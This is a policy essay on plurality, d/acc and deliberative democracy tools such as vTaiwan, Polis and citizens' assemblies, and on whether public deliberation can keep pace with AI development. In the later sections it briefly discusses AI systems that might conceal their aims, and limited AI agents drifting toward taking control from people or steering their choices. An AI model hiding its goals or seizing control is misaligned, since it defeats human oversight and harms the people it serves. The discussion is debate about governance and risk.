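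The sums that can be traced are small. The Computational Democracy Project received a cryptocurrency gift worth $122,555 in 2024, about 5 percent of its contributions that year. Metagov, a nonprofit that studies how online communities govern themselves, helps pay for a research project on better ways to give grants. The project has raised about $166,000. Open Collective's *Grant Innovation Lab* shows that Metagov contributed $27,500 and that nearly all the rest came from blockchain organizations, including $10,000 each from Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation.

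A larger amount may have come from Buterin indirectly. The Collective Intelligence Project lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder, and most of the institute's wealth came from cryptocurrency that Buterin donated in 2021. The project does not say how much the institute gave.

Buterin has favored other parts of d/acc in his recent spending. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* reports that he set the money aside for open technology in many fields, including systems of governance, but the projects it names concern computer chips, private communication and air quality. D/acc and plurality share people and ideas, but there is little evidence that Ethereum wealth funds most of the work on deliberation.

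### Working with the companies they want to change

Nearly every group in the table has some tie to an AI company. Google owns Jigsaw, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, employs Weyl. The AI & Democracy Foundation's team has helped several leading AI companies test democratic methods, although Ovadya expects companies to resist giving up power. These ties are partly unavoidable, because nobody can put public input into a company's model without the company's help.

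The Collective Intelligence Project has the greatest potential conflict of interest, because it both works with AI companies and tests their products. It says the companies are partners, not customers, and that it relies exclusively on charitable donations and does not currently accept money from "commercial partnerships or contractual relationships". This rules out the most obvious conflict, in which a company pays for a consultation and expects a favorable result.

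But the policy leaves a gap. The project's 2024 report acknowledges funding from Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the Jigsaw team. These gifts may be philanthropic, but they come from a company that sells AI models. The report gives no amounts, so readers cannot judge whether the project could manage without Google's money.

Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, found a less direct connection. The Collective Intelligence Project is one of three organizations that give Anthropic feedback on its election safeguards. Two of the project's funders, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, and Ford paid $5 million for its shares. Lucas was writing for the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, and was mainly concerned that the project's donors and advisers lean left. Anthropic replied that it works with institutions from across the political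 spectrum. The project did not answer his questions.

The shares give both foundations a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, but Lucas presents no evidence that they affected the project's advice. A more immediate problem is that the project advises Anthropic while its Weval platform grades models from many companies. If Weval found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models shortly before an election, the project would have to publish a result that embarrassed a partner whose cooperation it needs for other work. The project has shown some willingness to challenge the industry, for instance in a paper with Nathan Schneider on how AI companies could make their own governance more democratic, but a general proposal is easier to publish than a bad grade for a named partner.

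People also move between these projects and AI companies. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, later joined Anthropic as a researcher. Such moves can spread the project's methods inside the company, but they also mean the people best qualified to criticize an AI company may hope to work there.

More money from foundations would reduce the dependence on companies. For *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people, including Ovadya, Siddarth and Goldberg, on behalf of the Packard Foundation. They concluded that funders of civic technology should support projects through to large-scale use, not only at the start. If a foundation pays only for a prototype, the builders have a strong reason to turn to Google for the rest of the money. Shevin and colleagues also want funders to pay for independent measurement of AI's effects. This work would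 be more credible if grants guaranteed that researchers could publish without a company's approval.

### The same few names

Weyl holds more positions in the movement than anyone else. Besides leading his group at Microsoft, he chairs the Plurality Institute, founded RadicalxChange and advises Harvard's network, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality*. Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl* also lists him as co-chair of a network on faith, family and technology. Microsoft Research lists all four organizations as outside collaborators of his group.

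Tang is almost as widely connected. The Collective Intelligence Project hired Tang as a senior research fellow in May 2024. Tang also has a fellowship at Oxford and has served on the boards of RadicalxChange and the Plurality Institute. Allen has been a director of RadicalxChange and an adviser to the Collective Intelligence Project.

Such overlap is common in a young field and helps small groups cooperate, but it makes the evidence for these tools look broader than it is. Microsoft Research, RadicalxChange, Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project all present Taiwan as proof that the methods work, and Tang has worked for or with all four. Weyl and Tang would give less weight to votes from people who usually vote alike, and by that principle the four endorsements should count for little more than one.

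The organizations' best answer is that others can use their work without their help. Polis is open source, the *Plurality* book is in the public domain, and RadicalxChange has local chapters around the world that try out its ideas. Neither Weyl nor Tang sits on the board of the Computational Democracy Project or the AI & Democracy Foundation. RadicalxChange has also changed its executive director since 2024 and is still operating.

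RadicalxChange cites Japan's Team Mirai as a sign that the movement is spreading, but also says the *Plurality* book inspired the party. Bowling Green is a better example of independence, because residents could take part without having heard of Weyl or Tang.

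## The charge of techno-solutionism

Critics of these groups often accuse them of offering software for problems that software cannot solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term "solutionism" for this in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He defines it as the ideology behind attempts to recast complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm could easily optimize. He borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult for grand answers to disputed questions. He notes that Jane Jacobs, Friedrich Hayek and James Scott, among others, had already made similar complaints about planners and governments.

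Morozov objects that such solutions replace the original problem with an easier one, though he does not claim that they usually fail. For example, online courses in which students grade one another can teach facts cheaply, but universities also hope to teach critical thinking. A university short of money may choose the cheap version anyway, which weakens support for harder reforms. He adds that some of the inefficiency and ambiguity that engineers want to remove from politics is useful.

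Plurality's founders know this argument. *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?* (Farrell and Weyl, 2021) used Morozov's term to criticize Silicon Valley's habit of turning complicated situations into optimization problems. But Tang sometimes describes democracy in much the same way. In *Democratization* (2026), Tang calls it a "low-bandwidth technology" because people vote only once every few years, and suggests measuring polarization on social media as scientists measure carbon dioxide. If low bandwidth is the problem, better software is a natural answer. Critics reply that the obstacle is officials' unwillingness to share power, not a lack of information. They also argue that consultation can make a settled decision look democratic, that the participants are unrepresentative, and that the search for agreement hides real conflict.

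### Information or power

One vTaiwan case supports both sides of the argument about power. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Taiwan's finance ministry had spent about four years trying to write rules for selling alcohol online. Merchants, online shops and groups worried about underage drinking were not addressing one another's concerns. In March 2016 about 450 people began discussing the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol, that buyers pay by credit card, and that they collect their orders at convenience stores, where a child would probably be noticed. The government put these ideas into a draft bill in late April. Then a new government took office, withdrew all pending bills and did not pursue this one.

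The consultation removed a real obstacle, poor communication, but could not protect the result from a change of government. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government should have tried vTaiwan on pension and labor reform, which mattered to far more people than the digital issues it chose.

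Broader evidence also supports Hsu. In *When does digital democracy work?*, Chen analyzed 262 petitions on Join, the government's own platform. Petitioners were more likely to succeed in fields where new issues constantly arise, or where the main interest groups already shared an agenda with the government. They were unlikely to change policy where the government and social groups conflicted, or where experts dominated the decisions. All the petitions used the same platform, so the differences probably came from the politics around it.

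Supporters answer that Taiwan's method has always relied on more than software. RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government* gives much of the credit to a network of participation officers from 32 ministries, who rely on structured conversations with citizens and companies. On Join, an agency that agrees to take part must give a point-by-point answer to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. Tang also wants enforcement. If a foreign AI model causes measurable harm, Tang thinks a country should keep it out of its schools and workplaces until the harm stops.

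Madrid shows how much willing officials can do. *Algorithmic empowerment* (Tseng, 2022) describes a winning proposal to buy musical instruments for primary schools, over which the city had no authority. The city instead bought the instruments for its public libraries, which lent them to the schools. These replies are a good defense against the charge of solutionism because they treat institutions as essential. But anyone who makes this defense also concedes Hsu's point, because officials can answer point by point and still refuse.

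Michael Nielsen's objection would remain even if governments followed every result. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he admires much of d/acc but counts it among several visions of "technocratic capitalism", in which technology gives control to the people who make it. He does not think open-source code solves this, because although he could in principle rewrite his web browser, in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given".

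The best answer is that other people can change the software on the public's behalf. Gelauff lists versions of Polis that organizations in Finland, Slovakia, Brazil and elsewhere have adapted or rebuilt. One rebuilt platform, Agora, lets participants choose which statements to see. Still, few participants have any say over which version their government installs.

### Participation as cover for decisions

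A French poster from May 1968 conjugated the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit". *Power to the People?* (2022) takes the line as a warning about repeated waves of enthusiasm for participation that did not redistribute power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder by how much power they gave citizens. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies her ladder to AI and places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in its "tokenistic middle". *The Right to AI* (2025) uses a newer term, "participation-washing", for inviting people to take part without giving them real power or following up. Kao warned that vTaiwan could become "openwashing" if the government ignored its recommendations.

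Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why this happens even when officials mean well. They call it the "legibility trap", after Scott's idea that states simplify people's lives to administer them. An agency has to prove that it consulted the public, so it counts who attended and sorts their comments into categories. If residents discuss a plan for police cameras, a request to delete the footage sooner fits easily into the agency's report and may change the design, but a demand for no cameras at all has no obvious place in a report about how to install them.

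Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to screen families for the risk of child maltreatment, decisions about procurement and design came before any engagement with the community. Detroit fully documented its participation process on police surveillance, but the process changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organized against the city's facial recognition for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland did somewhat better. It has one of the country's strongest laws on public participation in buying surveillance technology, but the law makes an exception for urgent circumstances, and its own organizers immediately saw that officials could use the exception to avoid the rules.

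Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases do not show how common it is. They illustrate why a legal duty to consult may not be enough, since an agency can comply by producing the right paperwork. Pandey and Saxena contrast the cases with early Scandinavian experiments in workplace technology design, where trade unions gave workers power that did not depend on their employer.

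Supporters of consultation can reply that its records also help critics expose empty participation. Pandey and Saxena could make their case only because the agencies had published documents and community groups had put their objections on the public record. A government that consults nobody leaves critics with less evidence to use against it. Such evidence helps only if a court, a journalist or an opposition party takes it up.

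### Who takes part

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, expects people who join intensive deliberations to differ from the rest of the population. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of online deliberation, cites his warning and adds that gender, social status and knowledge can distort power among participants. Yang and Bachmann point out that many platforms put technical solutions first and overlook social inequality and differences in language and culture.

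A large turnout does not make the participants representative of the public. The biggest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants, but Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, ran it to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. The answers suited that purpose but would have been a poor guide to German opinion.

Better publicity might not help much either. *Online platforms of public participation* (2020) reports that 56 percent of Madrid's residents knew about Decide Madrid, but fewer than 10 percent had registered. Tseng found that well-connected residents used social media and messaging groups to gather votes for their proposals. Proposals on issues affecting immigrants and refugees, who had fewer such networks, tended to lose.

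Fishkin's remedy is to choose participants at random, and organizers can also pay them. Even then, the people who take part may not represent the population. The experiment in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) began with 2,006 people who matched Singapore's population on gender, ethnicity, housing, age, education and income. The researchers offered them about US$37 to deliberate, but the 510 who did so no longer matched the population perfectly.

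vTaiwan's volunteers told Tseng that they wanted a wide range of opinions more than a large turnout, but that is no defense when officials use the results to claim public support. A fair test would also compare online participants with the people who attend public hearings or lobby officials, who are hardly typical themselves.

### Consensus and conflict

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the goal of consensus itself. Habermas accepts that real discussions fall short of his ideal, but blames practical obstacles, such as people's inability to set aside all their own interests. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), Mouffe argues that the obstacle is more basic. People reason from ways of life that they did not reach by reasoning, and they could not argue without them. She compares arguing without them to trying to walk on ice that has no friction, an image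 she borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Mouffe concludes that when values conflict, any agreement excludes some positions, and power helps decide which ones. Presenting the agreement as simply rational hides this exclusion. She fears that people who find no outlet for their disagreement will become apathetic or turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. She wants democracy to turn enemies into "adversaries", who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what it requires, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". She also accepts compromises, as temporary pauses in the argument.

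Tseng, a Taiwanese researcher, applied this theory to the Uber consultation after three months of daily observation in the digital minister's office. Two moderators told her that when they prepared results for face-to-face meetings, they presented the points on which the opinion groups agreed and left out those that divided them. Tseng argues that this suppressed the conflict and led to street protests by Uber and taxi drivers in 2018 and 2019.

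The moderators' accounts are good evidence that they left out opposing views. The evidence linking this omission to the protests is much weaker, because the protests took place at least two years later and the drivers' incomes were at stake. Tseng also regrets the loss of an early idea to let drivers work for several taxi companies. But MIT Technology Review lists a very similar proposal among the seven final recommendations, so at least part of the idea survived.

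A petition on Join shows more clearly what a search for agreement can leave out. It proposed caning people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse, and more than 10,000 people voted. Some supported caning, some opposed it and others thought it too mild. They agreed on preventive measures, such as locks that stop a drunk person from starting a car. MIT Technology Review presents this as a sign that people had realized they were asking the wrong question. The locks may well save lives, but the consensus did not answer whether the state may beat offenders, which is also a real question. This is close to Morozov's complaint that solutionists turn one problem into another.

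Supporters can reply that the tools do not require consensus. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that participants in deliberative polling exchange views without being asked to agree. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes a project by vTaiwan and the policy institute Chatham House that began from the worry that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the range of opinion. vTaiwan's representatives said they used statements only to start in-person negotiations. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should stay visible when AI mediates a deliberation. Organizers could largely do this by reporting the main disagreements alongside the agreements.

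Mouffe says little about what would persuade enemies to start respecting each other. These tools might make a modest start by producing maps that show opponents hold a mixture of views.

### Whether Taiwan is a special case

When vTaiwan began, or soon afterward, Taiwan had a recent democratic movement, a shared fear of China, skilled volunteers and sympathetic ministers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* adds trust in the authorities to these advantages and concludes that other countries could not directly copy the combination. Tang has also said that Taiwan has "no perfect offering" for them. But high trust is an odd explanation for vTaiwan's origins, since the project grew out of an occupation of the legislature.

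Taiwanese scholars give this argument partial support. In *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?*, Lee and Kuo (2024) stress that digital tools can centralize power as easily as spread it, and that they serve democracy only where the will for it already exists. They describe Taiwan's civic groups as well educated and well equipped to help. Tseng traces both vTaiwan and Decide Madrid to mass protests followed by political reform, and finds that both faltered when politics changed again. Her comparison suggests that local conditions matter but are not unique to Taiwan. A study published by MODA likewise describes distinctive communities of civic programmers in Japan and South Korea.

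Favorable conditions may help explain how vTaiwan started, but they did not keep it influential. Chen's other paper, *Strong or thin digital democracy?* (2024), found that the open data policy of the 2010s did not give citizens an established role in government decisions. Tang was in government from 2016 to 2024, and the threat from China continued throughout. Yet The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* reports Hsu as saying that nobody had used vTaiwan for a major decision since 2018.

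### What binding authority would change

Some of these objections apply only when officials are free to ignore the participants, but others would apply to any tool, even one whose results are legally binding.

| Objection | What would confirm it | What the deployments show | Would binding authority help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is power, not information | Equally popular and practical proposals succeed only where officials are committed to them. | Madrid's budget proposals did far better than its policy proposals, but they were also easier to carry out. | Yes |
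| Participation gives cover to settled decisions | Officials cite a consultation to defend a plan that participants opposed and could not change. | Taiwan and California credited consultations with measures already under way, but most participants supported such measures. | Partly, because officials may still choose the question |
| Participants are unrepresentative, and online tools make this worse | A random sample gives different answers, and offline participants come closer to it. | Madrid's users included few young people, but none of these deployments made the offline comparison. | No |
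| Consensus hides conflict | Widely held views disappear before officials see the results, and the dispute returns. | vTaiwan's moderators left out such views on Uber, but the later protests may have had other causes. | No |
| Taiwan is a special case | The same tools achieve much less in places without its advantages. | Reykjavik funded residents' projects without a comparable outside threat, while vTaiwan declined at home. | Possibly, by relying less on a friendly minister |

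Officials can ignore a town meeting just as they can ignore a website, so giving up the software would not give participants more power, though giving them control of a budget might. But when participants' decisions are binding, it is more important to know who took part and which views the organizers left out. Only a small minority voted on Madrid's budget. If their vote had been advisory, the city could have corrected for the absence of everyone else before spending the money.

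## Can deliberation keep pace with AI development?

An assembly with binding powers would still have little influence over AI if its decisions came too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could barely write code four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Citizens can deliberate quickly, but turning their advice into an enforceable rule takes much longer.

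### From a question to an enforced rule

The times below run from the opening of each consultation.

| Consultation | Time to a recommendation | Time to a rule | Time to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan (2015) | 6 weeks | Within about 18 months, for higher fines | About 18 months, when Uber suspended its service |
| Online alcohol sales in Taiwan (2016) | A few weeks | Draft bill within two months, then withdrawn | None |
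| Scam ads in Taiwan (2024) | One afternoon | Under 4 months | 14 months, for the first fine |
| Bowling Green's 25-year plan (2025) | Over a year | None yet | None yet |
| AI and work in California (2026) | 5 months | 2027 at the earliest | None yet |

For Taiwan's law on scam ads, discussion took up only one afternoon of the 14 months. The work on the law took longer than the four months before it passed, because officials had started drafting it before the assembly met. Better software can shorten the discussion, but legislatures and regulators would need much of the remaining time even if they consulted nobody.

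If a leading company releases a stronger model every three months, roughly the pace of 2026, four new models would come out between Taiwan's assembly and its first fine. These releases hardly matter for scam ads, because a rule that advertisers must identify themselves works the same way whichever model made the fake video. Rules that describe the technology itself go out of date faster. Buterin gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of similar quality to the best ones for about $6 million. Slow procedures are therefore safest for rules that do not depend on the details of current models.

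### Which decisions can wait

Months of deliberation are most useful for principles that should last for years, such as how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Austin also cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. The figure does not show how long a pause people would accept or which safeguards should end it. Kevin Frazier (2026) likewise notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an October interview with Tang for the website Lawfare, that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly with several months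 could work through those details.

A few days or weeks of deliberation may be enough when a harm is already visible. Taiwan's participants knew about fake videos before they arrived, and one afternoon was enough to find out whether they still supported fines after hearing the arguments against them. Working out how scammers might evade the rules would have taken longer.

Decisions about releasing a model are harder to make through public deliberation. Suppose tests show that a new model finds security holes in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them. The company may want to decide within weeks, and it cannot publish the full results without helping attackers. A small assembly could hear the evidence in confidence, but its members would depend heavily on whoever explained it to them. They could contribute more by deciding in advance what a company must prove before any release,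 and checking afterward whether it did.

In an emergency that unfolds over hours, officials have to act alone. But an assembly could decide in advance who may shut a system down, for how long, and what they must later explain to the public. It could also review what they did, which matters because officials can abuse emergency powers, as organizers in Oakland feared with the city's surveillance law.

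### The short-timelines objection

All this assumes that there is time to write principles in advance. The AI safety researchers whose criticism Buterin found most compelling doubted it. They told him that d/acc would be a good plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but they thought AI might match people at most tasks within three years and far surpass them within another three. In that case, speeding up protective technology would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology. The objection applies to plurality as well, since the 14 months from Taiwan's assembly to its first fine would take up more than a third of the three years before AI might match people.

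Buterin replied in 2025 by asking which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away. His first choice was legal liability for damage. He would put it mainly on users, because they decide what an AI system does and liability would lead them to prefer tools they can control to systems that act on their own. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer or develop the systems. He also suggested holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give a hospital, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.

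Liability does not require guessing about future technology, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts award damages only after the harm. Amodei considers liability necessary but not sufficient, and Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees. Buterin himself points out that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

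If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt an ally or an army. If any of the three bodies refused to sign, all the machines would stop.

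Two years would be long enough for any of the consultations in the table to produce a recommendation, and for Taiwan's law to go from assembly to first fine. However, the bodies would need criteria in advance for withholding a signature, and an assembly could help write them. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

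### Tang's answers to Shapira and plex

In late 2025, Tang debated the same problem on Doom Debates, a show whose host, Liron Shapira, considers human extinction from superintelligence a near and serious danger. Tang also takes the danger seriously and has signed a public statement that ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war. But Tang would not estimate its probability, even as a wide range, because researchers cannot see well enough into current models. Shapira found this odd, since Tang gave a roughly 50 percent chance to a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100.

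Shapira compared d/acc to wearing a hard hat on an island during a nuclear war. Tang answered that defenses can improve along with the threats. In Taiwan, for example, people mainly need to report new kinds of scam ads, while an AI system recognizes the familiar ones and has them taken down automatically.

Shapira and Tang disagreed mainly about how much warning people would get. Shapira described a scenario in which researchers leave a model alone for a week and it designs dozens of successors, each more capable than the last. He thought governments would probably learn to manage AI if they had a century of trial and error, but not if they had only a week. Tang replied that smaller harms would come first and that societies could learn from these "small fires", as SARS had prepared Taiwan for Covid.

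This reply holds only if the small fires resemble the large one and come early enough. Taiwan had about 17 years between SARS and Covid. Victims of scam ads complained loudly, yet the first fine came 19 months after new police rules in October 2023. A system that concealed its aims might give no such warning, and Tang accepts that today's models could be hiding theirs. Tang therefore wants developers to switch to designs that people can inspect, and wants this to be a condition of deployment. Public deliberation could build support for this condition, but engineers would still have to invent the designs.

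In an exchange with Tang in the autumn of 2025, the alignment writer plex raised a different problem, doubting that Tang's kami, local AI systems with a limited purpose, budget and speed, would stay limited. plex argued that systems that pursue goals without limit tend to gain power over those that hold back, so without formal guarantees the kami as a group might drift toward taking control from people, either openly or by steering their choices. Tang replied that cooperative, limited systems can compete with unrestrained ones where defense is easier than attack, and that d/acc aims to create those conditions. But the defenses would have to be in place before the dangerous systems, so Tang's answer still depends on whether they can be built in time.

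Tang calls making a single AI system loyal "vertical alignment" and preventing conflict among many loyal systems "horizontal alignment". The Civic AI principles address horizontal alignment, so by Tang's own account, better coordination among people does not solve the problem of a superintelligence that ignores what people want. plex did see a use for Tang's skills in a large consultation asking people what future they would choose if they understood what technology could do. The answers could help define a goal for an aligned system, but they could not make a superintelligence follow it if it were misaligned.

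### Agreeing to slow down

Coordination could also help by delaying systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that AI companies and the US and Chinese governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag together, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and settles for a hare only when unsure the others will stay.

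Landemore and Tang assume that companies and governments would slow AI development if they were confident enough that their rivals would too. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p, which is more than 3 only when p is above 75 percent. Inspections that raised its confidence from 60 to 80 percent would therefore change its decision, even without penalties. But leaders who expect a decisive advantage from winning may prefer beating a rival that slows down to a shared slowdown. If they valued that win at 5, they would race even if they were certain the rival would slow down, and inspections alone would not stop them.

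Landemore and Tang also doubt that rivals will trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, as a witness all sides could believe. Its members could not inspect a data center themselves, so they would still need technical experts. China's government would also have to let its residents take part and speak freely.

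Amodei has offered the most specific plan for slowing AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he argued that AI's capabilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

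Estimates of the time this would gain are modest.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The estimates for AI research come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and those for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use a model from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are uncertain. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould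 and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much.

Lifland supports the wait but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He thinks progress must slow for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the plan more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Amodei answers the general case for a pause by saying that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

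Tang's position is closer to Amodei's. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) covers a Japanese television interview in which Tang said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems beyond human understanding should be redirected to areas known to be safe.

### An assembly inside the waiting period

A 14-day wait leaves time for little more than an afternoon of deliberation like Taiwan's, and participants would have to be recruited beforehand. A 60-day wait could fit a short citizens' assembly. DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly, which used an AI mediator, met for only three weekly sessions. Independent evaluators might report on the new model in the first two weeks, assembly members could question them and deliberate over the next four, and the agency could use the last two to respond.

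Organizers could not also recruit and train members and prepare balanced information in that time, so the assembly would have to exist already. It might have 300 members chosen by lot for one-year terms, with a third replaced every four months. Members would learn the subject before the first wait began, though they would gradually become less typical of the public as they gained experience.

The number of waits would also be a problem. If four companies each released a much stronger model every three months, there would be 16 waits a year, many of them overlapping. The assembly could examine only a few, perhaps those in which evaluators had found something alarming, and would have to set general rules for the rest. Amodei's proposed wait restricts only the use of a model to build better models, so members might still be discussing a model while the company was selling it to the public.

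The agency that can lengthen the wait is the natural one to convene the assembly, because it could act on the advice immediately. A law could require the agency to consult the assembly and publish its reasons before the wait ended. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes that citizens' assemblies set binding goals and limits for AI. That would avoid the delay of passing a new law each time, but lawmakers would first have to give up some of their power.

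Other proposals are international. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a deliberative process that would draw on citizens around the world. By August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had concluded that there might not be enough time to begin with meetings in person. She now proposes three stages:

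1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult people worldwide, and AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People deliberate online with one another, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can approve, change or replace it.

Collecting answers is the easy part, since Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in a single week. But even the first stage would take longer than a 60-day wait, and it would put the companies in charge of asking the public how to govern them. Landemore admits that the participants might be unrepresentative. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. The later stages are supposed to correct these faults, and she wants the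 United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favorable chip supplies, which would give the document some force sooner. But governments would have to agree on those penalties, and would have only a few years to do so if the short timelines are right.

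## Where plurality and d/acc agree and conflict

Landemore's plan for a United Nations assembly on AI fits plurality because Weyl and Tang want to improve existing institutions. Buterin worries more about who controls those institutions and wants people to be able to protect themselves if the institutions fail.

Plurality and d/acc start from much the same premises. Both hold that people can choose the direction of technology and that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to bad choices. They also prefer open software that anyone can inspect, copy and change, and they distrust concentrated power. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's warning that a closed race to superintelligence could centralize decisions about advanced AI. Tang likewise contrasts a "vertical race" with plurality, a "lateral diffusion of technical capabilities"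 in which each community steers the tools it uses. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin discusses the complaint that modern society consists of isolated individuals and powerful states with too little in between, which is similar to Weyl and Tang's criticism of "monist atomism".

### Leaving or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to a failing organization, leaving it (exit) or trying to change it from inside (voice). Buterin is quite sympathetic to exit. In 2023 he organized Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro where about 200 people lived for two months, and he has encouraged similar projects since. Buterin says Weyl puts such projects in the rival, libertarian camp. Weyl's examples include Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras with many of its own laws, and network states, which are online communities that acquire land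 and seek recognition from governments.

Buterin illustrates the difference with lab-grown meat, which Florida banned in 2024. Balaji Srinivasan, the entrepreneur who popularized network states, would ask how people who want to eat it could have their own city. Weyl and Tang would ask how to guarantee everyone's freedom to eat or avoid it within one society. The second approach would demand much less of most people, since a Floridian who wants the meat would need the law to change but wouldn't have to move.

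Zuzalu's successors suggest that self-government weakens when leaving is easy. Buterin noticed that they often dropped the new methods of governance that had been central to the early ideology. A founder or small team ran each community, and dissatisfied members could start their own version. He thinks this works well for a month-long gathering. But he found that the gatherings were becoming shorter and more like ordinary conferences, so he now wants permanent sites. Members with homes and friends nearby will find it harder to leave and will have more reason to demand a say. Buterin expects experiments with governance to resume, because he doubts that such communities can last without them.

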